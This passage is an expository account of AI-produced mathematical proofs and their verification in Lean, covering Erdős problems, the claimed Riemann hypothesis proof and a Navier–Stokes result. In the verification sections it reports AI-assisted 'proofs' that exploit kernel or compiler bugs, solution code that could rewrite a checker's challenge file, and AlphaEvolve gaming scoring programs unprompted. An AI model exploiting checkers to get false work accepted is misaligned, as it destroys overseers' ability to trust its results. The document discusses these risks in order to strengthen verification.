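Even deciding whether a solution was correct involved some judgement. Problem 1051 asks whether the sum of the fractions 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) must be irrational when the whole numbers aₙ grow fast enough. Aletheia justified an important step with the phrase "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four mathematicians accepted this, but a fifth thought it was not rigorous enough. They debated it and still disagreed, so the team used an answer from another run. Kevin Barreto, a team member, later formalised the solution in Lean.

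### Whether the answer fits the question

Most of the 50 misdirected answers came from ambiguous terms. Bloom's site explains which conventions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations, so it often used a different valid meaning. Better instructions would presumably have prevented many of these failures.

A model can also change a clear question, as happened in some First Proof attempts. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *QED* by having a separate AI agent compare the problem with the proved statement word by word.

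That comparison can't detect a mistake in the list itself. Aletheia solved Problem 75, which is about infinite graphs, exactly as Bloom's site stated it. Bloom had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated his own problem there, though he had stated it correctly in two other papers. In a stronger form of the problem, the missing condition was a limit on the size of the graph. Feng and colleagues discovered the mistake only after consulting outside experts.

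Problem 654 shows that an answer can be correct for the listed question and still leave much of the problem open. The question is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half of the points on each axis, at ±2ᵏ on the horizontal axis and ±3ᵏ on the vertical axis, for k = 10, 11 and so on.

A circle can meet each axis at most twice, so a circle through four of the points would contain two from each axis. By a theorem of elementary geometry, the two distances from the origin along one axis would then have the same product as the two along the other. But one product is a power of 3 and the other a power of 2, so no circle passes through four of the points. Each point on the vertical axis is equally far from (x, 0) and (−x, 0), so the n/2 points on the horizontal axis give only n/4 different distances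 from it. The points on its own axis add fewer than n/2, for a total of less than 3n/4. The same argument works for points on the horizontal axis, so the answer is no.

But elsewhere Erdős had also assumed that no three of the points lie on a line, and all of Aletheia's points lie on two lines. Aletheia's attempt at the version with this assumption was wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore counted the solution as partial, although it fully answers the question on the site.

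Formal proofs don't remove this difficulty. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that an agent working in Lean had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. The answer to Problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. This share may never settle on a single value as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use upper and lower densities. The agent disproved the statement for ordinary density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open.

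Joseph Myers made a similar point about the Aletheia study on the Lean community's forum. He wrote that formalising the answers would help to separate the 137 wrong answers from the 63 correct ones, but would do much less to show whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes DeepMind's library of open problems in Lean, suggests a partial remedy. The library includes easy variants of its problems, and if someone disproves a variant that ought to be true, the formal definitions are probably wrong.

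### Looking for an earlier solution

Feng and colleagues found it harder to search the literature than to check the proofs. In five of the nine known cases, Aletheia had located the published solution. In the other four, it produced an argument, and people later found an earlier solution. The team read Aletheia's logs and saw no sign of copying, but a model may have absorbed a solution in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

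Old solutions can be in places where nobody would look for them. A 1981 paper settles Problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. Aletheia found a simple counterexample to Problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's system Aristotle later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO team.

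Erdős Problem 333 asks whether every set of whole numbers with density zero lies within the sums of pairs from some much thinner set. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution from GPT-5.2, believing this was the first open Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had answered the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had now "fallen for this twice" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

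Even someone reading the 1977 paper could easily miss that it answers Problem 333. Its theorem deals with finite sets, and the paper mentions the extension to infinite sets only as a familiar process, without details. A reader has to know how to carry out that process to see that the theorem settles the problem.

A search that finds no earlier solution doesn't prove that a result is new, so Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty. They think it plausible that people found all the apparently new solutions years ago but didn't think them worth publishing.

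### Problem 728 through all the checks

Ten days after the mistake over Problem 333, Barreto and his friend Liam Price had a solution to Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) calls Problem 728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system acting autonomously. Barreto and Price did have some influence on the model, though. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to prompt it as if the problem were easier.

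The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

and asks how large the gap a + b − n can be. For example, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 have a gap of 2. Here 5! · 3! = 720, which divides 6! · 2! = 1,440.

The question is trivial if read literally. If a = n, the gap is b and both sides are n! · b!, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. The accepted solution rules this out by requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for a fixed positive ε. Under that restriction, it proves that for any positive constants C₁ < C₂ there are infinitely many examples whose gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The restriction is a judgement about what Erdős and his co-authors wanted to know, and no proof could settle whether it is the right one.

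To check the argument, Barreto used Aristotle, which produced a formal proof in Lean. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then used ChatGPT to help turn it into ordinary mathematics that people could follow. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. The condition then says that one binomial coefficient divides another:

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).

Ernst Kummer proved that the exponent of a prime p in the factorization of C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For m = 3, the binary sum 11 + 11 has two carries, and C(6, 3) = 20 is divisible by 2² but not 2³. The proof therefore needs a number m that produces many carries in every small prime base, while none of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. It counts the numbers between M and 2M that fail either condition and shows that, when M is large,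 at least one number in that range meets both.

A forum user called KoishiChan searched for earlier solutions and Tao found further related work, but nobody found an earlier solution. The closest work was Carl Pomerance's proof that for each fixed k, the number n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost every n. The new proof uses similar ideas but lets k grow with n and deals with a more complicated divisor.

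Even so, the result was modest. It gave a new answer to a reasonable reading of Problem 728, but by a method that a specialist already had. In the paper by Feng and colleagues, Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. Tao noticed that the method gives much larger gaps than the theorem claims. By the end of January, Pomerance had extended his own earlier work to reach similar results, though he knew by then that a solution existed.

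### Why "open" need not mean hard

Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until Bloom's website revived them. The solutions were often straightforward modifications of known techniques. A list of open problems doesn't show whether a problem has stayed open for 50 years because everyone who tried it failed or because hardly anyone tried.

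Mathematicians had little reason to try some of the Erdős problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most of them are individual questions whose solutions don't necessarily have broader consequences. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current AI models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging ...", a task he called tedious and thankless for people.

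In the Aletheia study, the experts thought none of the four new answers was enough for a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises, given the existing literature. They made a tentative exception for Problem 1051, which they found slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest. People and AI systems later worked together to generalise its solution into a research paper.

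### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Bloom had criticised the use of his list as a measure of AI progress because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. In 2026 he helped the research organisation Epoch AI build a better test, FrontierMath Erdős. He chose the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 that were open, and included only those for which a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The test states his selection as 68 conjectures in Lean, each of which a model has to prove or disprove.

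This means much of the checking happens before the test. Fifty of the formal statements came from DeepMind's library. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. At the launch, Epoch AI warned that errors might remain and said it was seeking further expert review. Most of the problems had attracted a lot of attention for decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than it was for Problem 333.

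The model works on a computer without internet access, and only its Lean file leaves that computer. A separate program called Comparator then checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the trusted version, and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Finally, it runs the proof through the kernel again. A correct argument that the model can't formalise gets no credit, so the scores may understate mathematical ability. A model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians would often accept that as a conclusive result about the conjecture.

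Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, disproving Problem 74 for $218 and proving Problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. At $300 an attempt, 68 attempts with two successes cost about $10,000 per success.

Epoch AI made extra attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Counting every attempt, Astra resolved five conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It succeeded in all six attempts at Problem 74 and all four at Problem 126, but in only one of three at each of Problems 548 and 571. A single attempt is therefore reliable for some problems but can easily miss others that Astra is able to solve.

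The fifth was Problem 1, which asks how small the largest member of a set of n positive whole numbers can be if all the sums of its subsets are different. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra's had a largest member of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. The solution cost $405, too much to count towards the official score.

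This problem dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It had not been neglected, and Adamczewski and Bloom say the same of three problems that AI had solved earlier, numbers 90 (the unit-distance conjecture), 146 and 183. All three were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the solution of these three problems as a "watershed moment".

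This is good evidence that the obscurity of the problems doesn't explain all of AI's successes. It is weaker evidence that the solutions contain deep new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solvable with a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. They expect experts to need time to tell whether a solution contains a deep new idea or only such a change.

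In August, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of these solutions appeared together in OpenAI's October release. The 25 per cent solved can't be compared with Astra's 3 per cent, which came from one attempt per conjecture on a fixed budget. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's release came from attempts at about 4,000 problems, and about half of its manuscripts were unverified when they appeared.

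## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Epoch AI could mark 340 attempts at Erdős problems without a mathematician reading them, because each attempt had to produce a Lean file that a computer could check. The case for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis so far rests on the same kind of check, since nobody has read the whole proof. How much the check establishes depends on what the computer verifies and what people still have to verify themselves.

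### From a Lean file to the kernel

A Lean file usually contains instructions for building a proof, such as the commands `obtain` and `exact` in the theorem about even numbers. Lean runs these commands and assembles a proof term, one long expression that spells out the whole argument. The kernel checks only this term, so it makes no difference to the check whether a person or a language model wrote the commands. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms".

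Suppose the library contains the theorem that if n is even then n² is even, under the name `sq_even`, and that k is a proof that 6 is even. To check that `sq_even 6 k` proves that 6² is even, the kernel looks up the statement of `sq_even`, substitutes 6 for n, and confirms that k proves that 6 is even. If k instead proved that 8 is even, the kernel would reject the expression, although a person could easily see how to repair it.

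The kernel has already accepted `sq_even`, so it doesn't recheck that proof. Checking a long proof consists of a great many small checks like this one. A person who misread one line in 10,000 would misread about 1,700 lines of a 17-million-line proof, and would probably do worse towards the end. The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof gave up from exhaustion. A longer proof takes a kernel longer to check, but the kernel applies the same rules to the last line as to the first.

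### Axioms and placeholders

Most of Mathlib rests on three axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second applies when objects are sorted into classes, and it puts related objects in the same class, as 1 and 13 are the same hour on a clock. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which provides a member of any nonempty collection. Mathematicians use all three routinely.

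Authors can also add axioms of their own. Someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then "prove" it in one line. A more common gap is `sorry`, a word that Lean users write where a proof is still missing:

```
theorem all_even (n : Nat) : ∃ a, n = 2 * a := by
  sorry

#print axioms all_even
-- 'all_even' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean compiles a false theorem with only a warning if its proof uses `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` shows whether a theorem depends on `sorry`, even if the `sorry` is in an earlier theorem that this one uses.

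Placeholders are also a convenient way to set a problem. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* has a file for the Riemann hypothesis that ends with a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. A solver has to replace the `sorry` with a proof that uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones. The collection marks its versions of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete and "not a valid target" because their Lean statements are unfinished.

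### When 2 − 3 equals 0

A proof with no gaps can still prove the wrong thing. In Lean, a function has to return a value of the promised type for every input. Subtracting one natural number from another therefore has to give a natural number, and when the true answer is negative, Lean gives 0:

```
example : (2 - 3 : Nat) = 0 := rfl
```

In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. This convention is sensible, but it can change the meaning of a formula. Fermat stated that the only natural numbers with y² = x³ − 2 are x = 3 and y = 5. If someone copies this equation into Lean using natural numbers, x = 1 and y = 0 also satisfy it, because 1 − 2 is 0. An AI system asked to find another solution could submit this one, and the kernel would rightly accept it. Writing the equation as y² + 2 = x³ removes the false solution.

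### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

In a post on the blog Xena on 12 November 2026, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions for anyone judging an AI-generated Lean proof. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Only a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics can answer this, though it often takes just a minute or two.

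In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González 2025) announced a Lean formalisation of a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later Michael Rothgang, another user of the Lean forum, quoted a code comment that labelled the zeta function a "stub", a stand-in for a definition. Lean's check of a theorem about a stand-in establishes nothing about the real zeta function.

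Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's main claim. Buzzard reports that, of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper can easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

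The question is much harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem's statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

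He thinks the best evidence that this statement is right is Axiom's proof of it. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described a different group, the real one would normally be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. But this argument doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to admit extra groups, because that would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

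### Whether the code compiles

Compiling the code makes Lean run all the commands, build the proof terms and pass them to the kernel. The main difficulty is finding a computer that is big enough. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem contains 29,511 theorems, by Anthropic's count, in about 13 million lines. Buzzard tried to compile it on his own machine, which ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

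Buzzard also first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because a Lean file can run programs and could in theory delete his files.

### Whether the code proves the stated theorem

Since the file with `all_even` compiles too, someone still has to check that the code proves the theorem without extra assumptions. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's last theorem that Lean marked as correct. The "proof" used a command called `native_decide`, which runs a compiled program and accepts the result as an axiom (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). This saves the kernel a long calculation but requires trusting the compiler as well.

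The program cut a piece out of a string of text, starting at an extremely distant position. Lean's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled program returned the entire original. Together, the two results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel worked correctly. Running `#print axioms` showed a fourth axiom beside the three standard ones, so anyone who allowed only those three would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch five days after the report.

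Comparator, the program Epoch AI used for its Erdős test, automates this check. The person doing the checking writes a challenge file that contains only the statement and a `sorry`, and Comparator compares the submitted solution with that file. Even a challenge file written after the solution gives people an "easy-to-inspect version" of the theorem, as a user wrote in a Lean community discussion.

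Careless use can invalidate Comparator's verdict. Its documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, warns against compiling the solution before running Comparator, because malicious code in the solution could rewrite the challenge file. Comparator would then confirm that the proof matches the altered statement. According to the documentation, the verdict also depends on the assumption that the Lean kernel is correct.

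### Whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel

That assumption failed in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, but it exploited the way the kernel handled certain nested definitions and didn't contain a counterexample.

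Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to their account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The trick worked even against Comparator, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, had been fixed only days earlier. It was less serious because it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel. Comparator users were safe from it, according to Lean's notes on that fix (2026).

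The usual protection against a kernel bug is to check the proof with a second kernel, written by other people in another programming language, because two independent programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreements between kernels also reveal bugs that neither would catch alone. Writing a new checker can reveal bugs too. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean, and work on it uncovered a soundness bug.

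Even this protection failed in the Collatz case. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that the false disproof also passed an independent checker called nanoda. Nanoda didn't share Lean's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to do that by accident. A system rewarded whenever a checker accepts its output is more worrying, since AlphaEvolve repeatedly found flaws in scoring programs without being asked to. Adding more checkers makes this harder, because a false proof has to exploit a bug in every one of them.

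### Seventeen million lines and a four-page note

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge put a four-page note and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his website. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the proof's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Serious work began on 6 October, and Alpöge dates the full result to 16 November.

The approach goes back to 1969, when Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. His proof uses a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make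 zero sense", and relied on the Lean code to settle any doubt. He released no readable paper, so there was no written argument to compare with the Lean version.

The same article expected the checks to take weeks. They took about a day, mainly because the hardest part of Buzzard's list, the statement, was already done. The zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which has a finite value only when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1, and the hypothesis is about where the extended function equals zero. Apart from its layout, Mathlib's definition reads:

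```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The definition has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean it must have one, just as 2 − 3 must. Mathlib assigns it a nonzero value there, so the condition s ≠ 1 doesn't exclude any zeros.

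Alpöge could not have adjusted this statement to suit his proof, because Loeffler and Stoll's paper on the formalisation had passed peer review in June 2025, well over a year before he finished. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate of 21 November, adds that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition carefully.

Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an article which reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first outsider to do so, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University. Everyone who compiled the code obtained the same export, a file that lists the definitions and proof terms but contains no commands to run. Even if the original 17 million lines had contained malicious code, it could not have interfered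 with a program that read only the export.

To establish what the code proves, the community wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and isolates the statement. Checks with two tools, Comparator and con-leche, showed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement exactly. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

Lean's official kernel then accepted the export, as did nanoda and several other independent checkers. Lean4lean reached its limit on computing steps in five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Kumar's trick would not work on a checker with such a guarantee. The guarantee doesn't normally cover the computer that runs the checker, but faults on many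 different machines are very unlikely to make the checkers all accept the same false theorem.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That leaves out a possible mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which every checker would have inherited. Such a mistake is very unlikely, because Mathlib contains proofs of many known facts about the function, and a wrong definition would probably have made some of those proofs fail.

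HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also looked at whether the proof yields other statements that are known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful extra test, because some equivalents don't mention the zeta function at all. In one that Jeffrey Lagarias found, σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly if

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln Hₙ

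for every positive whole number n. For n = 6, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.8. A formal proof of this inequality for every n would confirm the hypothesis even for someone who distrusted Mathlib's definition of ζ.

### Which generalised hypothesis

Alpöge's note also claims the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a name that mathematicians use for statements of different strength. His version covers Dirichlet L-functions. These resemble the zeta function, but each term has a coefficient that follows a repeating pattern. The simplest one with alternating signs is

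L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

One Dirichlet L-function gives information about how the primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The generalised Riemann hypothesis says that any zero of a Dirichlet L-function with real part between 0 and 1 has real part ½.

Elliptic curves and many other objects also have L-functions, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't cover all of these L-functions. Some results that assume "the generalised Riemann hypothesis" therefore remain conditional. The claim that Alpöge and Howell's curve has rank exactly 31 is probably one of them, because such calculations normally need the hypothesis for other L-functions, and theirs also assumed further conjectures.

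The joint certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, stated in Mathlib as `RiemannHypothesis`, so anyone who relies on the generalised version should look at its statements separately. Sutherland's record covers five main theorems, including the generalised ones, and the same checkers accepted their proofs. There is no particular reason to doubt the generalised result.

### After the certification

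Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science. He also wrote a draft explaining the mathematical methods to colleagues. Alpöge expects the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", according to Quanta Magazine. Press coverage up to early December mentions neither a shorter proof nor any challenge to the Lean verification. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 4 December 2026) still called the result a "claim". This seems to be journalistic caution, since nobody had reported an error.

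The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it could not award the prize before late 2028. On 2 December its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that discussions were continuing and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge was eligible. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era." Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that the institute will consider the award only once formal verification is complete. The Lean communities had finished their verification eleven days earlier, so this presumably refers to the institute's own procedure.

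## When the written proof and the machine-checked proof differ

Unlike Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, announced ten weeks earlier, came with a written paper as well as Lean code. In such a case, readers need to distinguish between the statement that the Lean code proves, the theorem and argument in the paper, and the achievement that the company announces. A Lean certificate covers only the first, so people have to compare that statement with the other two.

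### What OpenAI claimed about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where ν measures viscosity and f is an outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute's description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman, contains four statements. Statements A and B say that without an outside force, a flow that starts smoothly can always continue smoothly for ever. Statements C and D say that for some smooth start and some smooth force, no such flow exists. A and C concern infinite space, and B and D a space that repeats periodically. A proof of any one of the four is eligible for the prize, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* explains.

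OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem. In its construction, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. One can choose a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force will usually blow up too. In OpenAI's flow, the huge terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

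Announcing a solution was therefore fair under Clay's rules, although OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. The announcement does not mean that a fluid can blow up without an outside force, because C and D don't settle that question.

The system's agents found the argument after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean code. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that mathematicians were still struggling with the 166-page manuscript but that few thought it was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano said that because the code had compiled, "the community seems to have the consensus that it is correct". Here "it" could mean the theorem or the manuscript. The compiled code is a good reason to accept the theorem, but it supports the manuscript only if the code follows the manuscript's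 argument.

### A correct translation of a wrong proof

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 6 October 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In one, an AI system is given a written proof and a theorem already stated in Lean, and has to produce a Lean proof of that theorem, which need not follow the written one. In the other, it has to translate the written text itself, including every definition, lemma and argument.

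A small example shows how far apart these can be. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. This is wrong twice over. At x = 0 the product is −1 while the original expression is 1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. They asked for the argument in Lean, and the model returned a correct proof with the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Such a proof can be very short:

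```
example (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A system that revises its code until Lean accepts it tends to repair a faulty step from the written proof, because a faithful translation of that step would not compile. Lean then accepts the code, but the written proof is still wrong. The system may also replace a correct step with an easier one.

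### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Navier–Stokes code departs from the manuscript. One is Lemma 8.6, which deals with smooth functions F of two variables that repeat with period 1 in each and average to zero. It solves

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

for φ. The manuscript bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m by the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs order m + 5.

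We can see where these numbers come from by splitting F into waves labelled by pairs of integers k = (k₁, k₂). Solving the equation divides each wave, apart from a constant, by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This divisor can be small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, so the wave becomes about 34 times larger. In general, the division enlarges a wave by at most a constant times |k|, the length of k.

If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave labelled k has size at most a constant times 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. The division multiplies this bound by |k| and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ, which leaves 1/|k|³. The number of pairs k at distance about r from the origin is proportional to r, so the total is roughly the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a sum of terms like 1/|k|⁴, which requires F to have one more bounded derivative.

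By this calculation, the manuscript's four-derivative estimate looks right. The weaker estimate was enough for the Lean proof, because a smooth function has derivatives of every order. But Lean's kernel never checked the manuscript's estimate, so anyone using it elsewhere can't cite the Lean code as support.

The other difference is in the uniqueness argument. Statement C is that no smooth flow of finite energy exists for all time, so the proof must construct a flow that blows up and also rule out a second flow, with the same start and force, that stays smooth. The manuscript does the latter by taking two solutions and showing that their difference w is zero. As part of this argument, it bounds the effect of the pressure within a region of size R in terms of R and the size of w. The bound in Lean also depends on how steeply w varies.

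The arguments behind the two bounds also differ. The manuscript cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a version of it that is much easier to prove but brings in the derivative of w. A likely reason is that citing the original theorem in Lean would have meant formalising its proof first.

According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI has confirmed it. GPT-6 Astra described the mismatch in just over three minutes per passage, but the researchers had told it which passage they suspected.

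### One theorem, perhaps two proofs

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript contains an error. Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

Two mismatched estimates are weak evidence that the manuscript and the Lean code follow different strategies, though they may. In both cases the Lean code has a close counterpart to the manuscript's estimate, which suggests that it follows the same plan but differs in the details. It is unclear how often the details differ, because the researchers examined only a small part of the manuscript closely.

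Either way, the theorem has strong support, but the manuscript still needs a referee. OpenAI could ask an AI system to write a new paper from the Lean code, but someone would then have to check that the paper matches the code. The mismatch is also harder to spot than the ones Buzzard found in October. In those cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, which a reader can discover by comparing two statements. Here the main theorem may match even though a lemma on page 95 does not.

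### Harder than the halting problem

The same paper contains a theorem that faithful autoformalisation is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

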